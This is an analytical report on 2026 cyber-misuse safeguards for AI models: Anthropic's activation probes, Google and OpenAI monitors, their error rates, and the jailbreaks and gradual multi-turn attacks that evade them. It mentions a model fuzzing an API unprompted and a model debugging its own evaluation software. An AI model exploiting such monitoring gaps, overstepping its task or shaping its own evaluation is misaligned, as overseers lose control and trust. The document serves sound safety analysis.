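| Opus 4.6 | 83.20% | 99.59% | 91.75% | 95.59% |
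| Opus 4.5 | 77.80% | 97.35% | 93.07% | 96.52% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% | 95.10% | 96.56% | 98.20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% | 96.73% | 84.92% | 86.07% |

With the additions, Opus 4.6 complied in two of the 490 malicious runs, down from about 82 without them. Failures in permitted runs also fell, from about 50 to about 27.

Both results improved, which is a little surprising, because instructions that make a model more cautious would normally make it refuse more honest users as well. That happened when Anthropic first used the current version of the test, in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the additions then in use raised that model's refusals of malicious requests from 69.39 to 96.33 per cent but cut its success on permitted tasks from 88.85 to 81.48 per cent. After Anthropic rewrote the system prompt before release, refusals rose to 99.17 per cent and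 success on permitted tasks recovered to 87.71 per cent.

The Haiku figures show that the test's scores depend on how Anthropic has trained the model and on the instructions the model receives. The probes affect neither, and they do not change the response unless another system acts on the probes' scores. Opus 4.6 would have scored 83.20 per cent whether the six probes had flagged all 490 malicious runs or none.

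Anthropic could have tested the probes on the same prompts by running the probes during all 1,100 runs and counting the flags. The counts would have shown how often the probes detected malicious requests and how often they wrongly flagged permitted ones. The roughly 82 runs in which the unaided model complied would have been the most informative, because the refusal had already failed and only another safeguard could have caught the misuse. Anthropic published no such count with the test results or in its description of the safeguards.

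The 99.59 per cent refusal rate probably overstates how often the model would refuse a determined attacker. Anthropic said it would use both additions in Claude Code, but developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so 83.20 per cent is probably closer for them. The attackers of 2025 also got around Claude's training in Claude Code itself, using cover stories and innocent-looking tasks, which are much harder to refuse than a prompt that openly asks for malware.

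The refusal rate also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In an older test, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 150 malicious coding requests with no additional safeguards, and the model refused all but one, or 99.3 per cent, compared with 83.20 per cent on the 49 prompts under the same conditions. Anthropic described the older test as saturated and useful only for spotting a sudden decline.

For legitimate users, the results were slightly worse than the launch post implied. Anthropic wrote in the post that Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of "over-refusals", or failures to answer harmless questions, of any recent Claude model. But in the Claude Code test, it completed fewer of the permitted tasks than Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5, both with and without the additions. Both claims can be true, because over-refusal covers every subject and this test focuses on security. Anthropic called the decline from Opus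 4.5 minor, which is reasonable for a difference of about one percentage point. Even with the additions, though, Opus 4.6 failed about one permitted run in 23, and Anthropic had not yet added any blocking.

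## How activation probes detect misuse

Anthropic has not published the design of the six cyber probes it announced in February. The closest guide is its Constitutional Classifiers research on another kind of harm, published in January. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described its cyber probes as "similar to those used in" that research. Google DeepMind also published a paper in January on probes that detect cyber misuse of its Gemini models, and Reflection AI described another cyber probe in November. All three companies describe the same basic technique, though Anthropic's cyber probes may differ in the details.

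### Reading the model's activations

A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, then revises the list in dozens of successive layers before it produces the next token. Training the model to predict text causes these numbers, called activations, to reflect what the text is about. A request for ransomware and a request for a backup program may share many words but still produce consistently different activations. A probe is a small classifier that detects these differences.

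Mathematicians treat the list for one token as a vector, h. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant, b. If w stands for the list of weights, the total is w·h + b. This total is called the logit, and a higher logit means that the text looks more harmful. A standard function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

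score = σ(w·h + b)

Suppose a model had only three activations for each token, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1. The logit would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and the score would be σ(1), or about 0.73. Real probes do the same calculation with far more activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., Anthropic, January 2026) gives the example of a probe that reads 4,096 activations from each of 46 layers, or 188,416 per token.

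The weights work only for the model that produced the activations, because another model may use the same positions in the list for something else. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes probes as tied to a single checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and raises the question of whether they remain valid after routine updates. When Anthropic tested similar safeguards on two models in June 2026, it used the same data for both but trained a separate probe for each. To protect Sonnet 4.6 in the same way as Opus 4.6, which came out 12 days earlier, it would therefore have had to train a new set of probes.

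### Training on labelled conversations

Engineers find the weights from examples. They collect conversations, label the harmful ones 1 and the harmless ones 0, run each through the language model and record the activations. The language model does not change. A computer then adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce a penalty for wrong scores. For a score p, the usual penalty is −ln(p) if the conversation is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless. For the score of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 in the first case and 1.31 in the second.

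Training a probe is difficult partly because it scores every token, while a label often covers a whole conversation. Two users might both start by saying they maintain a photo viewer that crashes on long captions. One then asks for a patch, and the other asks for a program that will infect everyone who opens a picture. A probe trained to match the label at every token would learn to score the shared opening at 0.5, even though the opening is harmless.

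Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving each token a share of the penalty in proportion to e^(z/τ), where z is the token's logit and τ is a setting they fixed at 1. If three tokens have logits of −4, −4 and 2, the last carries more than 99 per cent of the penalty. The probe can therefore score the innocent opening of a harmful conversation low with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, one token wrongly given a high score carries most of the penalty, which suits a system in which a single alarm can stop a response.

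In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) trained probes on finer labels. They had a language model divide about 52,000 training conversations into more than a million chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and label the chunks separately. A harmful request and the refusal that follows it can therefore have different labels. Probes trained on these labels were better at locating the harmful part of a session, while probes trained with one label per session were better at detecting whether the session contained any harm.

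### From token scores to an alarm

An odd word in harmless text can produce a high score by chance, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token has a logit of 10 and the 15 before it have logits of −5, that token alone would score above 0.9999, but the average logit is about −4.1, which gives a score of 0.02. When the probe monitors live conversations, they use a running average instead, because it requires storing only one number from token to token.

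The operator must also choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold detects more misuse but also flags more legitimate work. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on 1,000 harmful security requests and 750 harmless ones. At the higher of two thresholds, it detected 67.6 per cent of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0 per cent of the harmless ones. At the lower threshold, the same probe detected 78.7 per cent of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7 per cent of the harmless ones.

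Choosing a threshold means deciding which mistakes matter most. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper published in January, chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. It weighted wrongly flagging ordinary prompts most heavily, at 50, followed by missing attacks at 5 and wrongly flagging harmless security questions at 2.

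Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar decision about Claude Fable 5, a stronger model the company first released in June 2026. Anthropic set its classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. It called these requests a "safety margin" and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can stop a response before the next token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, but it can only record what it detects. Anthropic therefore might not need new probes to move from the detection it announced in February to the blocking it said it might introduce, but it would need a system that acts on their scores in time to stop a response.

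### What a probe costs

The traditional alternative is a second language model that reads and judges the conversation. That model must process all the text from the beginning, whereas a probe reuses numbers the first model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that their example probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small language model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

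Probes slow a model more in practice than their added computation alone would, because a server that may block a response has to hold each token back until its score arrives. Alfano and colleagues measured this with 64 people using a model at once. When the probe shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8 per cent and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With an extra processor for the probe, output fell by 0.6 per cent.

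A probe that takes little compute can also reduce the use of a classifier that takes more. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, evaluates the exchange. The system then combines the two logits, giving 55 per cent of the weight to the probe and 45 per cent to the classifier. The probe's threshold can be low because passing it only triggers this second check.

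Researchers compared this design with three others. Paid testers tried to find serious jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards and produce detailed dangerous answers.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
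| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The probe saved a lot of compute because it replaced the small classifier, which had to read all the traffic and accounted for about 77 per cent of the third design's compute. The probe itself used almost none, and it sent only about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the classifier tended to share fewer mistakes than two ordinary classifiers did, so each could correct some of the other's.

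The evidence for greater security is weaker. Testers found one serious jailbreak of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the third design's rate, the expected number would be fewer than two, so the difference could be chance. The final system also refused slightly more live requests than the two designs before it. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that refusals fell from 0.38 per cent, a figure from an earlier study, to 0.05 per cent, but most of that fall came before they added the probe.

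The 0.05 per cent figure counts every refusal, including correct ones, so it is not a false positive rate. The Hacker News (2026) made the same point about Anthropic's later statement that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in under 5 per cent of sessions. More importantly, the figure does not describe Anthropic's cyber probes, because the system in the January paper guards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few ordinary customers ask anything that resembles a request for a nerve agent, but programmers routinely ask about crashes, memory and network access. Even on weapons, the probe flagged more legitimate scientific questions than the classifiers did.

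### Long inputs

Google's probes are a closer comparison because they detect cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues trained them on activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes score only what the user sends, not the model's answers. Google has since deployed probes based on this research with the public versions of Gemini.

Long inputs were the main difficulty. Someone using a model to search for flaws may give it an entire codebase, and Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens. The simplest way to score an input is to average the scores of its tokens, which works tolerably well for a short question. But in a million tokens of ordinary code, a harmful request of 50 tokens makes up one part in 20,000 of the average and barely changes it. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe using this average missed 99 per cent of the attacks in long inputs.

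Using the highest score anywhere in the input avoids that problem but raises more false alarms, because a million-token input contains many harmless passages, any of which might score high. A version of the linear probe that used the highest value of a running average missed only 1.7 per cent of the long attacks but flagged 13.6 per cent of harmless long inputs.

Kramár and colleagues then tried attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token instead of weighting them all equally. An ordinary attention probe trained on short inputs still missed 88 per cent of the long attacks. Adding long inputs to the training data cut the miss rate to 1.3 per cent, but made training 22 times as expensive because the recorded activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

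They avoided most of that expense by changing the probe's design. Their preferred probe takes a weighted average over every 10-token run and uses the highest one. A harmful passage therefore stands out no matter how much text surrounds it, and a single odd token is less likely to raise an alarm. The table compares the designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they instructed to judge the same prompts.

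| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless long inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, short training inputs | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
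| Attention probe, long training inputs too | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe had an error of 2.64 per cent on the combined measure, against 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When they sent Gemini the 8 per cent of prompts about which the probe was least certain, the error fell below that of either alone. The uncertainty in these comparisons is wide. Still, two laboratories working on different harms both ended up pairing a probe with a language model.

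### Errors in security work

In the first two columns of figures in that table, the preferred probe wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions, almost ten times the rate. The security questions included requests to explain how a famous breach happened and to review code for vulnerabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse, so the weakness is not limited to probes. An AI company could truthfully report a very low false positive rate across all its customers while security professionals encountered a much higher one.

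Attacks that developed gradually were also harder to detect. In conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns, the preferred probe missed 26 per cent of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 per cent. This is a serious gap for a probe used alone, because the attackers Anthropic caught in September 2025 had divided their work into small, harmless-looking tasks.

Alfano and colleagues reported better detection with a newer probe, which carries a summary of the earlier conversation forward from token to token so that each score can reflect it. The probe detected 93.1 per cent of the harmful chunks in their test sessions, compared with 72.7 per cent for the language model Kimi K3 used as a classifier. It also flagged 5.4 per cent of the harmless test sessions, many of which were difficult cases, and 0.56 per cent of 3,217 harmless sessions of ordinary programming.

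The 93.1 per cent figure probably overstates how well the probe performs. A language model labelled the chunks, and Alfano and colleagues left out of the test any chunk that the model could not classify as harmful or harmless. The excluded chunks are likely to include much of the work in which attackers are hardest to tell from defenders.

The nearest figure from Anthropic is for Fable 5. In the June 2026 system card, the company reported that the model's cyber safeguards, a probe followed by a language-model classifier, flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The safeguards flagged attempts after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some of the work by then. Anthropic did not publish how often they flagged legitimate security sessions. The result is also weak evidence about the February probes because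 it comes from a later system, trained on a large set of cyber attacks and mainly on long tasks.

### The three categories Anthropic monitors

The Mythos Preview system card, published two months after the Opus 4.6 announcement, contains Anthropic's first description of what its cyber probes detect. The probes covered three categories of activity.

| Category | Anthropic's example | Legitimate use |
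|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine | Very rare |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Some, but an attacker could cause significant harm |
| Dual use | Detecting vulnerabilities | Frequent, with some potential for harm |

Anthropic did not say whether the six probes for Opus 4.6 followed the same scheme. If they did, the search for 500 flaws would have counted as dual use, and the attempt to write exploits for Firefox as high-risk dual use. Anthropic had publicised both projects that winter and spring.

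The probes did not block anything on Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered that model only to organisations it had vetted, and wanted them to be free to use it for defence. For strong models on general release, it planned to block prohibited uses and, "in many or most cases", high-risk dual use, but it announced no plan to block the third category.

This order is sensible because the categories differ in the share of requesters who are honest. That share affects how useful an alarm is as much as the quality of the probe does.

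### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an AI company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its probe detects 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. The probe then raises 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones (0.1 per cent of 999,900), so about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

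m × d ÷ (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

where m is the proportion of requests that are malicious, d is the proportion of malicious requests the probe detects, and f is the proportion of legitimate requests it flags. When m is very small, even a tiny f produces more false alarms than real ones. If 1,000 of the million requests were malicious instead of 100, the same probe would be right about 49 per cent of the time. This is why a company can block requests for computer worms with more confidence than requests to find vulnerabilities, even if the two probes are equally accurate.

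A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a slower classifier reviews the 1,095 alarms and keeps 95 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the false ones.

| Invented example | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Probe and second check | 90 | 50 | 64% |

The company would now wrongly block about 50 legitimate requests instead of 1,000, but it would miss 10 malicious requests instead of five. The gain depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both mistook the same harmless phrases for an attack, the second would confirm many of the first's false alarms. The finding by Cunningham and colleagues that probes and classifiers make different mistakes is therefore important to the design.

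The invented error rates are too low for cyber work. At the rates Kramár and colleagues measured for their preferred probe on short prompts, the same million requests would produce about 91 real alarms and 7,000 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 78 would be real. A company could hardly block customers because of such alarms, but it could use them to choose which conversations to examine more closely.

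False alarms also accumulate over a long session. If a probe wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of requests, and a user makes 200 independent requests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. An agent working through a large codebase might make that many requests in an afternoon. If one alarm stops the session, the user is much more likely to notice the safeguard than the 0.1 per cent rate implies. For this reason, Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of whole sessions flagged.

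Real requests are not independent, though, so a small group of security professionals could face nearly all of the false alarms even if the average rate were the same as in the example.

### When attacker and defender ask for the same thing

Better training and thresholds can reduce all of these errors except the one that occurs when people with different intentions send identical text. If the developer of the photo viewer and a thief both give Claude the same code and the same request for a picture that triggers the flaw, the activations are identical and the probe gives both requests the same score. Whatever threshold the company chooses, it will either block both requests or allow both.

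When malicious and honest users send the same request, even a perfect probe could only estimate how often that request is malicious. If 1,000 people sent the same words and 10 of them were thieves, the best score for each person would be 0.01. A threshold below 0.01 would stop the 10 thieves along with 990 honest users, while a higher threshold would let everyone through.

Most conversations contain more clues than this. A developer may go on to ask for a patch, while a thief may ask how to send the picture to victims or what ransom to demand. A probe that takes account of the whole session can use these differences. Alfano and colleagues describe an invented session in which a user asks the model to overwrite a company's billing records beyond recovery and presents this as routine work. Their probe flagged the request, but Kimi K3 did not. However, an administrator legitimately shutting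 down an old system might make a very similar request, and flagging it would be a false positive.

The text of a request usually lacks the information needed to distinguish misuse from legitimate security work. In a later account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic wrote that penetration testing and exploit development are high-risk because they imitate malicious activity, and that the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones only in their context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The activations reflect only what the user has typed, and a user can lie about both, as the attackers in the two 2025 campaigns did.

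To treat the two people differently, a company therefore has to learn something about them outside the conversation. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview by vetting organisations before giving them access, which let it run the probes without blocking anyone. Fable 5 was open to the public, so Anthropic blocked exploit development for all users, honest or not, "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

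## How outside observers judged the announcement

Most of the outside reaction in February 2026 concerned the 500 flaws. Security specialists disagreed about how impressive the findings were, but few mentioned the probes or the prospect of blocking. One who did discuss the safeguards doubted that anyone could prevent misuse, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had been more cautious with a rival model.

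### Reactions to the 500 flaws

On Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, one user complained that Carlini and colleagues' post, *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days* (2026), "reads like an advertisement for Anthropic, not a technical article". The user who had shared the link, lebovic, agreed that it was light on detail and sounded like marketing, but thought that Anthropic's researchers were sincere and that the model was a real advance. lebovic wrote that while they were investigating a leading AI company's public API the day before, Opus 4.6 had started fuzzing it on its own initiative and found a vulnerability after more than 100 uninterrupted steps.

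This single account is a small piece of evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic's rules allow such testing only with the owner's consent. lebovic did not mention having consent, although many companies invite outsiders to test their systems. Nothing seems to have stopped the session, as one would expect if the new probes could detect misuse but not yet block it.

Other commenters attacked the evidence. One mocked the OpenSC finding as a text search for a command programmers already know is risky, and thought the Ghostscript finding looked easy too. The CGIF bug is harder to dismiss because finding it required understanding the compression method, but Anthropic later credited it to Mythos Preview. In a second thread, *Opus 4.6 uncovers 500 zero-day flaws in open-source code* (2026), a user suspected that Anthropic had picked its best examples and asked for a full list with severity scores.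 A commenter on security writer Bruce Schneier's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026) made a similar complaint, calling the coverage "breathless speculation" based on a company's blog post.

Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, responded to people who were laughing at the claim by writing that the vulnerability researchers he talked to "do not think this is a joke" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argued that language models are unusually well suited to vulnerability research because flaws follow patterns, a huge number of examples are public, and a model can test each guess and learn from the result.

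Mozilla's severity ratings the following month showed that Ptacek was right about the model's ability, but the sceptics were also right that three examples could not establish how severe the 500 flaws were.

Another Hacker News user thought the main danger was to maintainers, who already received many false bug reports generated by language models. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, had recently stopped paying rewards for bug reports after years of such submissions. Anthropic's staff checked their own findings before reporting them, but the new probes would do little about other people who ask Claude to look for flaws and submit its answers unchecked, because those people are not attackers.

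### Doubts that anyone could prevent misuse

Josh Bressers, who hosts a podcast on open-source security, was one of the few specialists to discuss the safeguards directly. In *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, he wrote that Anthropic would try to prevent misuse but that this was "probably impossible to do". He argued that even if the company could admit only honest users, attackers could use other companies' models or openly available ones.

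That argument is about how much one company can achieve, so it could be right even if Claude's safeguards worked perfectly. Anthropic also made a more modest claim than the one Bressers rejected. It called the safeguards "a meaningful step forward" in detecting misuse and responding quickly, but did not promise to prevent misuse.

Bressers was more worried about open-source projects. Many of their maintainers were close to burnout, and he expected even accurate reports to create a lot of work, because security patches are harder to write than ordinary ones. Organisations that use the software would then have to install hundreds of updates a week. Anthropic had warned that the usual 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it might not suit the speed and volume of AI discoveries. Bressers replied that many organisations already could not keep up with that schedule.

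The consultancy Futurum Group's *Claude Found 500 Zero-Days. Who Patches Them Before Attackers Arrive?* described the probes as a way to "detect and block" misuse in real time, as if blocking had already begun.

### Fortune's comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6. Nolan wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had taken "a more cautious approach". The company had rated the model "high" for cyber risk, delayed full access through its API and reserved sensitive uses for vetted professionals. Another Fortune article, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026), also described "unusually tight controls". OpenAI's documents support much of this but show that the controls on access were looser than Fortune suggested.

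| | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for safeguards | A written threshold for cyber risk | Staff judgment, with no cyber threshold |
| Detection | A topic classifier, then a reasoning model | Six activation probes; later steps undisclosed |
| Response to risky requests | Blocking, or rerouting to GPT-5.2 | Cyber blocking possible in future |
| Access on launch day | Paid ChatGPT plans, but no API | Website, API and major cloud platforms |
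| Vetting for security work | Trusted Access for Cyber | None announced |
| Published tests of the detectors | Error rates and successful jailbreaks | None |

OpenAI's rating came from its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks. Goldman reported that OpenAI had committed not to release a High model until it had put safeguards in place.

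OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. The company used three early-warning tests, each with a minimum score:

- professional-level capture-the-flag challenges;
- CVE-Bench, in which the model attacks real web applications without seeing their source code;
- Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks that the model must break into from start to finish.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass all three. On Cyber Range, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

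OpenAI treated a pass on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. It applied the rating to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could no longer rule that level out. Sam Altman, its chief executive, sounded more certain when he posted that the model "hits 'high'". Irregular, a security company that tested the model, called the rating "a conservative deployment posture" in its *Model Evaluation*. The model had completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks.

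OpenAI was the more cautious company on this point because it had promised in advance to act on uncertain evidence, whereas Anthropic added safeguards at its own discretion. Opus 4.6 might well have triggered safeguards under a rule like OpenAI's too, since Anthropic said the model had saturated all of the company's current cyber tests.

But OpenAI had also helped to create the risk. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described the model as the first OpenAI had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". Anthropic may not have been very different in this respect, since it wrote that it had been working to improve abilities that help defenders.

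### How well OpenAI's monitor worked

OpenAI's monitor checks prompts and answers in two stages. A fast classifier detects whether the text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning language model classifies it as low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use or a harmful action, such as stealing passwords from someone else's system.

OpenAI classed "agentic vulnerability research", in which the model searches for flaws with little supervision, as high-risk dual use. Two months later, Anthropic published its own categories and put finding vulnerabilities in the least restricted one. OpenAI would therefore probably have classed Anthropic's search for 500 flaws as high-risk.

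OpenAI published the reasoning model's recall, which is the share of high-risk or harmful content it catches, and its precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Text checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

When checking answers, the monitor missed about one in nine high-risk or harmful examples, and roughly three in four of its alarms were false. OpenAI chose difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, so ordinary cases should be easier. But misuse is rarer in live traffic than in most tests, which would make a larger share of alarms false. The first classifier also misses some cases, because OpenAI set it to catch at least 90 per cent of cybersecurity content and the rest never reaches the reasoning model.

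OpenAI also paid for attacks on the reasoning model. In 1,375 hours, testers found six complete universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six sample requests. Other testers spent 2,151 hours looking for prohibited content that the monitor failed to block, and experts confirmed 132 such failures. OpenAI concluded that getting past the monitor took a lot of effort, and released the model, promising to fix the gaps.

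The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed much less effort. It developed a universal jailbreak that used a single message in about 10 hours of manual work. The jailbreak succeeded on about 78 per cent of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. A real attacker who tried 200 times might attract attention, because OpenAI also tracked each account's behaviour over time. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's conclusion about the effort required.

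These results are poor, but Anthropic published nothing comparable about its cyber probes, which might have done better or worse. OpenAI also listed weaknesses it had not solved. False alarms could delay the detection of real attackers, and an attacker might divide a campaign into low-risk steps, as the group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 had done. OpenAI called this second problem "under-studied".

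### Who could use GPT-5.3-Codex

Nolan wrote that OpenAI had put more sensitive uses behind additional safeguards, including a programme for vetted security professionals. According to OpenAI, anyone with a logged-in account had the advanced cyber abilities by default, and only people who frequently used them for high-risk work had to verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber to keep them. Nolan's description could easily have led readers to conclude that everyone outside the programme had no access.

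The work covered by the programme included penetration testing, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and taking malware apart to study it. OpenAI still monitored members and could remove their access if they often sought help with harmful actions. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also invited security teams that needed more permissive models to express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme. The company offered $10 million in API credits for defensive work. Like Anthropic, it admitted that its safeguards might affect legitimate security work, but it let the people affected apply for access.

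It is unclear how much the monitor blocked in practice. OpenAI described it as a system to "monitor and block" both high-risk dual-use and harmful actions, which is hard to reconcile with giving logged-in users high-risk abilities by default. In its launch post, OpenAI mentioned only that it might send some risky requests to the older GPT-5.2.

Rerouting a request probably did more to hinder a long attack on a network than a search for vulnerabilities. A version of GPT-5.2 completed only 47 per cent of the Cyber Range scenarios, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex. But in the Irregular results that OpenAI published, that version did slightly better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, at 80 per cent against 72. Irregular ran the two models with different software, which may explain the gap in its results.

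OpenAI's rerouting also annoyed some customers. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a user reported that the model had become slower on 12 February and that the logs named GPT-5.2, even though the user had already verified their identity. On OpenAI's own forum, under *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and quoted OpenAI's plan to tell people when it rerouted them. Two complaints don't show how common the problem was, but some OpenAI customers were already experiencing the kind of friction that Anthropic had only predicted.

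OpenAI's API delay is weaker evidence of caution than Nolan implied. It made large-scale automation harder, and Anthropic imposed no such delay. But OpenAI had also launched GPT-5.2-Codex, a model it had not rated High, without API access. During the delay, anyone with a paid ChatGPT plan could still use the Codex coding agent. Both hacking campaigns that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 used Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent product.

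Fortune was right that OpenAI was more cautious than Anthropic, chiefly because OpenAI had a written threshold and identity checks. OpenAI also disclosed much more about its detectors. This does not establish that OpenAI's model was harder to misuse, because neither company published a measure of misuse that would allow a comparison.

### The complaint against OpenAI

Four days after that article, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. At the High cyber level, the framework called for special safeguards against a model that might deceive its developers or sabotage safety research. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large AI companies to follow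 the safety frameworks they publish.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets each company choose its own plan. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

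The dispute was about a model acting against its developer, so it does not undermine the comparison of safeguards against hackers. But the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a commitment only because OpenAI had made one. Anthropic had set no cyber threshold for Opus 4.6, so nobody could make the same complaint about that model.

### Criticism of how Anthropic decides

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 2* (2026) that it seemed "not okay" for Anthropic to lack cyber thresholds at AI Safety Levels 3 and 4. In his comments on the cyber chapter, he otherwise mainly reported test scores and complained about missing details from the government testers. He did not assess the probes there.

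He mainly criticized the process for deciding whether a model is safe to release, which he said was "breaking down". As models passed one test after another, Anthropic surveyed its staff, and its leaders then decided on the basis of "vibes". In the most important survey, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given better supporting software. A yes would have been a reason for stricter protections.

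Five of the 16 survey respondents at first gave answers suggesting that such a replacement was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as none out of 16. Mowshowitz wondered whether the follow-up had in effect reminded them how much depended on their not saying yes. He also objected that the survey asked whether replacement was more than 50 per cent likely. He argued that a company has to show that a danger is very unlikely to rule it out, and that even a 10 per cent chance is too high.

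The second objection is stronger because it holds even if all 16 employees answered honestly. It also applies to hacking, where Anthropic had not defined any level of ability it needed to rule out.

Anthropic disclosed another weakness in the testing process. Under time pressure, its staff had relied on Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing the model. The company did not think this had posed a significant risk, but acknowledged that a model with harmful aims could use such work to influence its own evaluation.

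Mowshowitz nevertheless agreed with the decision to release the model and thought other companies' evaluations were substantially worse. Some of the people he quoted were harsher. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, called the reliance on a survey "crazy" and contrary to the spirit of Anthropic's original scaling policy.

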